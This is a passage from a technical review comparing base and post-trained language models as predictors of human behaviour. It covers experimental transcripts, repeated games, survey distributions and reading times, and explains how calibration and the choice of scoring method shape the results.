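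Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They scored the predictions by how often a question the model could answer received a higher value than one it couldn't, where 0.5 is chance. After training on trivia alone, the largest model scored 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion test. When the training also covered story completion, arithmetic and programming, the story-completion score rose to 0.853. Calibration transferred even less well than the ability to rank questions, and the trivia-trained models were mostly underconfident on other tasks. Good calibration on a set of facts is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on a quite different psychological task.

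### Confidence ratings in psychological tasks

Psychologists often ask participants how sure they are of an answer. The earlier distinction between studying a model and predicting people also applies to a chat model's confidence ratings.

Suppose 40% of people say the capital of Australia is Canberra and 50% say Sydney. An accurate model that is well calibrated to facts might give Canberra a probability of 97%, while a model that predicts people's answers well would give it 40%. Neither probability is a mistake. Raising the first model's temperature would lower its confidence but would not make it match people's answers, because Canberra would still rank above Sydney. Similarly, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect their theory to guarantee calibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions target misconceptions and so differ from the model's training text.

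People's confidence ratings are also often too high, so a perfectly calibrated model would be a poor stand-in for participants in a study of overconfidence. An overconfident chat model could resemble them by accident, while giving high ratings on different items. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's ratings with human ratings of the same items.

An opinion item such as "Most people can be trusted" has no answer key, so ECE in its usual form can't be computed. Researchers can still compare the option probabilities with the proportions of people who choose each option, as the next section discusses. There is no particular reason to expect a temperature fitted to trivia questions to suit that comparison, because it corrects the model's confidence for how often the model is wrong about facts, not for how much people disagree about trust.

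## Which model better predicts human behaviour

Base models usually predict people's responses better than chat models do when the prompt includes a record of the person's earlier behaviour. Chat models have done better on single decisions without such a record, and large chat models do better on survey questions if they can write out percentages. The result also depends on the scoring method, because some methods penalise overconfidence heavily and others hardly at all.

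### Complete experimental sessions

Psych-201, the dataset that Binz and colleagues assembled, contains transcripts of experimental sessions, including the instructions, the stimuli and every response. In one session, the participant had to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it doesn't. The participant pressed R for "bunkpunk" and "westscheme", but also for "seaplane", which is a real word. A model that predicts people well has to assign some probability to such mistakes.

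At each response, the model has read everything up to that point, including the person's earlier responses. Its loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to what the person did next. The researchers compared each post-trained model with its base model on participants they had set aside for testing. They expressed the difference as Cohen's d:

d = (mean loss of post-trained model − mean loss of base model) / standard deviation of the losses

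A positive d means that the base model predicted human behaviour better than the model it was compared with. Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the average d per experiment was 0.11 when base models were compared with instruction-tuned models, 0.14 with reasoning models and 0.07 with models extended to process images. The base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

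These effects are consistent but small, since psychologists conventionally call even a d of 0.2 small. If both models' losses followed bell curves, a random loss from the instruction-tuned model would exceed a random loss from its base about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The value of d is small partly because losses vary greatly from one response to the next under both models. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation of the losses were 1. A d of 0.11 would then mean that the tuned model typically gave each human response about 10% less probability than its base did. Over a session of 100 responses, the two models would differ greatly in how well they fit the person, though either could still be a poor predictor.

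The best model overall was the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, with an average loss of 1.557. With natural logarithms, this means the model typically assigned a probability of about 21% to what the person did. That figure can't be compared with a single chance level, because some experiments offer two options and others ask for free text.

### Newer models, templates and sharpening

The gap between base and instruction-tuned models was larger in newer generations of Qwen.

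| Generation | Average d, instruction-tuned against base |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved across generations, so the growing gap doesn't show that newer chat models predict people worse than older ones did. The chat models may have improved too, but less than their bases. The trend also comes from one developer's models, and that developer changed both its pretraining and post-training methods over the same period.

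The prompt format doesn't explain the gap. The main results use plain transcripts for every model, and adding the chat models' own templates made their predictions worse in all three families, most of all in Qwen3.

Sharpening is a more serious alternative explanation, since overconfident predictions have a high loss even when they rank the answers correctly. But sharpening alone would not change how often a model's top answer is correct. When Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options, the post-trained models picked the person's choice less often than their base models did, so post-training must also have changed which option some models ranked first.

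The researchers conclude only that more deterministic output does not explain all of the loss, and their test doesn't show how much it does explain. To find out, they could fit a temperature to each chat model using data from some participants and measure the remaining gap on others.

Post-training made models fit human behaviour less well in every domain, most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models are well suited to language tasks because they are models of human language, and that training on reasoning replaces human heuristics with correct answers. The suggestion about reasoning is consistent with the earlier finding that ChatGPT came to avoid the intuitive errors people make on reflection problems. Binz and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, for example by comparing trials people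 got right with trials they got wrong.

### Decisions with and without a history

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* compared 120 pairs of base and chat models on 10,050 human decisions in four groups of multi-round games. In bargaining, a person accepts or rejects a proposed division of money. In persuasion, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller's message about a product's quality. In negotiation, a person can accept a price, reject it or trade with someone else. The fourth group is two ten-round games with fixed payoffs. One of them is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

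The prompt gave the rules and the history of play, then stopped just before the next decision. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the possible decisions and correlated them with what people did, coding acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. They also tested single-round games and choices between two lotteries. Each cell below gives the number of model pairs in which the base model had the higher correlation, followed by the number in which the chat model did.

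| Task | Whole game | First round or only decision | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 to 4 | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 to 4 | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |
| Negotiation | 25 to 1 | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Repeated games with fixed payoffs | 81 to 13 | | |
| Single-round games with fixed payoffs | | 14 to 57 | |
| Choices between lotteries | | 28 to 62 | |

Over whole games, the base models predicted people's decisions better in 213 comparisons and the chat models in 22. Some differences were very large. In bargaining, the correlation between predictions and people's decisions was 0.45 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and −0.03 for its chat version. For the 70B models, the correlations were 0.39 and −0.27. The larger chat model thus tended to give a higher probability of acceptance to offers that people rejected than to offers they accepted, which an increase in confidence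 alone would not produce.

The count of 213 to 22 covers only about half of the 480 possible comparisons. The researchers excluded a pair from a game if either model gave the permitted decisions less than 80% of its probability on average, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. Without these filters, the base models won 380 comparisons to 100, which reduces their advantage from about ten to one to about four to one. Neither count is clearly the right one, since the full set includes models whose rescaled probabilities mean little and pairs in which both models predicted badly.

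The base models stayed ahead when both models in a pair were given the same format instead of their native ones, winning five times as often as the chat models in plain text and 5.3 times as often in the chat template. They also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, some of which told the model to be selfish or to predict a participant's decision. The difference in format therefore did not create the advantage, though it may have increased it. The study's very small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence because the comparisons are not fully independent. Qwen models supply 32 of the 120 pairs, and some chat models appear in two pairs with different bases.

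### Norms, payoffs and context

The study attributes the reversal to a normative bias from preference training, in which judges reward answers they approve of, such as fair and cooperative ones. People in repeated games, however, bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them. They have less opportunity to do this in a single-round game, so their choices are closer to what theory recommends.

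To test this, the researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium of each single-round game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. The correlation with the equilibrium was about 0.62 for people's choices, and averaged 0.41 for the chat models and 0.28 for the base models. The chat model was closer to the equilibrium in 59 of 76 model pairs. The researchers also argue that if post-training had merely damaged the models, they would have done worse everywhere.

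That argument rules out general damage, but a chat model could produce the same results without any preference for approved behaviour if it responded more to the payoffs. This would raise its correlations with both the equilibrium and people's choices. Similarly, post-training seems to have made models respond more to résumés in the hiring study.

The history of earlier rounds could explain why the advantage reverses in later ones. It shows how this particular person plays, and pretraining trains a model to continue a document in keeping with what came before. A chat model has learned to give answers that are good in themselves, which may make it rely less on the person's pattern of play.

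Psych-201 also includes choices between lotteries, and its results are some evidence that context matters. Its transcripts contain the participant's earlier choices, and the base models predicted risky choices better than the chat models did. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, each lottery was presented alone, and the chat models did better. If they did better only because people follow theory more closely when choosing between lotteries, they should have done better in Psych-201 too.

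The two studies also scored predictions differently, so comparing them isn't conclusive. A direct test would give the same pairs of models each lottery once by itself and once after other choices by the same person. The games study doesn't establish whether its result depends on the use of history, modelling the opponent or the novelty of each sequence of play.

### Questions on which people agree or disagree

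Predicting survey answers usually means predicting how a group will respond, with no record of any individual's behaviour. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets for this task, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality tests. Each prompt describes a population, such as US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The model predicts how that population's answers to one question are distributed.

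The score uses total variation distance, the measure that Meister and colleagues used:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction from people / average distance of an even prediction from people)

An even prediction gives every option the same probability, and the average in the denominator covers all questions in the dataset. If even predictions are 0.30 away from people's answers on average and the model's prediction is 0.15 away on one question, the model scores 50 on that question. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that always makes even predictions scores 0 on average.

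Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a question with two options is a split of about 76 to 24. Where people were more divided, the base models did better.

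The correlation between human entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, which makes it much stronger than the relationship for individual questions. In a regression on single questions, as entropy rose from 0 to 1, the base models' distance from people fell by 0.25 and the tuned models' distance rose by 0.10. The regression also controlled for the dataset and the model, but explained only 17% of the variation in distance.

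The base models could have an advantage on divided questions only because their probabilities are nearly even whatever the question, like the averaged ones in the census experiments. The score divides by an average over the dataset, so an even prediction scores 100 on a question where people are evenly split and below zero on one where they nearly all agree. A better test of whether base models can predict how people disagree would be to check whether they also rank the options correctly on divided questions.

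Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the mode-seeking objective of RLHF, but a tendency towards narrow distributions would predict it whatever its source.

### Token probabilities and stated percentages

SimBench also used a different readout for each type of model. Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities and asked the tuned models to write percentages, because each method suited its type of model. When they read the tuned models by token probabilities instead, every tuned model they checked did much worse, often scoring far below zero. SimBench's results therefore agree with those of Psych-201 when both use probabilities, and the tuned models' advantage appears when they can state a distribution.

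Even then, it depends on size. The table gives overall scores for some of the pairs.

| Model | Base, token probabilities | Tuned, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |

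To write down a population's answers, a model must understand the request and know something about the population, which small models may not be able to do. Of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a chat model from early 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. Hu and colleagues report that its predictions were still closer to an even split than to people's actual answers. The best base model scored 15.9, but the largest chat models have no public base version for comparison.

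Preference training (DPO) raised scores in the 13B and 32B OLMo 2 families, so it may not be what harms prediction. In the 13B family, the score fell from 13.8 in the base model to −20.5 after instruction tuning, then rose to 9.4 after DPO. In the 32B family, it fell from 15.9 to 11.3, then rose to 19.8. In the 7B family, it fell at both stages. All the tuned checkpoints answered by stating percentages, so DPO may have made the larger models better at writing a sensible distribution rather than at predicting people when their predictions are measured in other ways.

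Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to divide the effect of tuning into two parts. Tuning reduced the entropy of the model's output, which lowered the score by 1.74 points. The rest of the effect raised the score by 6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction-following. The net gain was about 4.7 points.

The larger part probably includes the benefit of the different readout, because no tuned model shared a readout with its base. The loss of 1.74 may also be specific to stated percentages. Narrowing could cause a much larger loss for chat models in a study that used their option probabilities, which are more concentrated. Researchers could separate these effects by testing both versions with both readouts.

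Longer reasoning didn't improve the stated distributions much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it had a budget for reasoning, and GPT-4.1 fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. OpenAI's o4-mini rose by 1.2 points with more effort. Hu and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning is a poor match for people's often heuristic answers. The reasoning models in Psych-201 did not reason before each response, because the score used the probability of the response at its place in the transcript. These results give little evidence that reasoning first would have improved their predictions.

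### Surprisal and reading times

Stated answers are much less useful for predicting how people read. Psycholinguists predict reading times from a word's surprisal, the negative log of its probability given the earlier words. Kuribayashi and colleagues computed surprisal with 26 language models from 2023 or earlier. For each model, they fitted two regressions to people's reading times. Both used the length and frequency of the current word and the two words before it, and one also used the surprisal of all three. A model's score is the improvement in fit from adding surprisal, so higher is better. There were two sets of reading times, one from eye-tracking and one from people revealing the text bit by bit at their own pace. The table shows the scores for five pairs.

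| Pair | Eye-tracking, base | Eye-tracking, tuned | Self-paced, base | Self-paced, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.44 | 9.13 | 5.44 | 5.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 | 9.06 | 5.35 | 5.49 |

Binz and colleagues cite the study by Kuribayashi and colleagues for the claim that base models predict reading times better than their tuned versions. But when the study's regressions used the surprisal of the word that appears, the tuned model did better in eight of ten comparisons. When they instead used two measures of the model's uncertainty about the next word, the tuned model did worse in 13 of 20 comparisons. Kuribayashi and colleagues describe the effects within pairs of base and tuned models as inconsistent.

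The main evidence offered against tuning comes from a broader trend among base models. Those that predict text less well tend to fit reading times better. OPT 125M, one of the smallest models, scored 15.65 on the eye-tracking data, compared with 10.30 for OPT 66B. This may be because large models can predict words that a human reader would find surprising.

Tuning also makes models worse at predicting ordinary text, so on this trend it should improve their fit to reading times. But in 32 of 34 combinations of model, measure and dataset, the tuned models fell below the trend, meaning that they fit reading times worse than base models that predicted text equally well. This was true even where they fit better than their own base models. Small base models predicted reading times best, so a researcher who only wants the best predictor would choose one of them over either version of a large model.

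Kuribayashi and colleagues also asked tuned models to rank the words in a sentence by how much effort they take to read. The rankings barely correlated with people's reading times, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.12. Surprisal from the same models correlated with reading times at 0.25 to 0.32 on the eye-tracking data and 0.16 to 0.19 on the self-paced data. When the models ranked words by probability instead, their rankings mostly correlated at about 0.1 to 0.2 with their own surprisal values.

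Kuribayashi and colleagues report that Hu and Levy (2023) had already found that direct probabilities work better than prompted answers for judging whether sentences are grammatical. They also cite work from about the same time by Kauf and colleagues (2024) on how instruction tuning affects what models know about language.

These results can be reconciled with the success of stated percentages in surveys. People often write about what others believe, and polls publish percentages, so a model can learn to describe a distribution of opinions. But hardly anyone writes about how many milliseconds a reader spends on a word. That information may be implicit in the statistics of text, which surprisal measures directly, without the model being able to state it.

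### Descriptions of people and training on their behaviour

Researchers often try to improve a model's predictions by describing the participant. Binz and colleagues tested this by placing a short interview before each transcript, covering the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores, where available. The effect ranged from a loss of d = 0.02 to a gain of 0.02, with no benefit for base or tuned models in general. It was negligible even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

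This is consistent with GPT-3's success with voters' backstories, because party and ideology nearly determine many people's votes, whereas age and education are weak predictors of which of two buttons someone will press next. The transcripts in Psych-201 also contain the person's own earlier responses, so after 50 choices by an impatient participant, a questionnaire score for impatience may add nothing. Binz and colleagues did not report whether descriptions help more at the start of a session, when the model has seen little of the participant's behaviour.

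Predicting the answers of a named group is also hard. In SimBench, the five best chat models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower at predicting a specific group's answers than at predicting the general population's answers to the same questions. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the typical drop is probably smaller. Their test doesn't show that naming the group made predictions worse, because the answers to be predicted changed along with the prompt.

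Training a model on human behaviour improves its predictions more than describing people in the prompt does. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on Psych-101, a dataset of choices from psychology experiments and the predecessor of Psych-201. On new tasks from Psych-201 outside that training data, its fit to people improved by an average d of 0.28. This estimate is quite uncertain (standard error 0.10, 95% interval about 0.08 to 0.48), but the gain is about twice the average loss from reasoning training. Training on SubPOP's survey answers also improved prediction of opinions.

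Centaur's advantage was less clear on SimBench, which differs more from its training data. It scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the Llama 3.1 70B base model and 16.6 for the ordinary chat model. The chat model's lead may come from how the predictions were collected, since it stated percentages while the other two gave token probabilities. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to predict divided answers than the chat model did, and that the chat model did best where people agreed. Minitaur, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained similarly to Centaur, scored 14.5, so more parameters did not guarantee better predictions.

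### How the score changes the ranking

Two scores can rank the same models differently, even with the same readout. Suppose many people receive two offers, and 70% accept the first while 30% accept the second. The table shows how three invented models would score.

| Model | Predicted acceptance, first and second offer | Average log loss | Average distance | Correlation with individual decisions | Top answer correct |
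|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 55%, 45% | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Overconfident | 99%, 1% | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Cautious, wrong order | 45%, 55% | 0.74 | 0.25 | −0.40 | 30% |

The overconfident model has by far the worst log loss, the score Psych-201 uses for its main result, although it correctly predicts which offer people prefer. The third model predicts the wrong preference but has a lower loss. Total variation distance, which SimBench uses, ranks the models in the same order with a smaller gap. The correlation used in the study of games doesn't distinguish between the first two models. Sharpening can change a correlation when there are more than two predicted values, but it affects correlation much less than log loss.

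The findings from repeated games and Psych-201's accuracy test are better evidence than log loss alone that post-training changes which responses a model predicts. SimBench's scores can't distinguish this change from a narrowing of the model's predictions without further analysis.

A study can also measure how closely a model's own behaviour resembles people's, without asking it to predict anyone. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) had 35 models take part in seven psychology experiments. It summarised each model's behaviour with ten measures, including how much risk the model took, how it explored unfamiliar options and how strongly it preferred immediate rewards, and compared these with the average for people.

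Models trained with RLHF were closer to people than models without it. Their average distance from people across the ten measures was 11.7% smaller. They looked about twice as close on a two-dimensional map of the measures, but such maps distort distances. In a separate analysis that accounted for which models shared a base, RLHF was also associated with confidence ratings that better distinguished good choices from bad ones.

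The 11.7% difference is between two groups of models, not between paired models. The RLHF group included GPT-4 and Claude, which were among the most capable models of the time. The other group included several models with instruction tuning but no RLHF, and at least nine versions of Llama 2 modified to handle longer texts. Capability and model family could therefore account for part of the difference. Llama 2 70B and its chat version, one pair that the study discusses, performed equally well in a game about inflating a balloon without bursting it, but took opposite approaches to risk. Models in this game tended to risk either nothing or everything, while people on average do neither.

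CogBench also ran every model at temperature zero, so each one always gave its most probable response. A model can match the human mean on all ten measures and still predict individuals poorly, because people differ from that mean and vary from one trial to the next. RLHF could therefore bring a model's typical behaviour closer to the human average, as in CogBench, while lowering the probability it gives to what particular people do, as in Psych-201.
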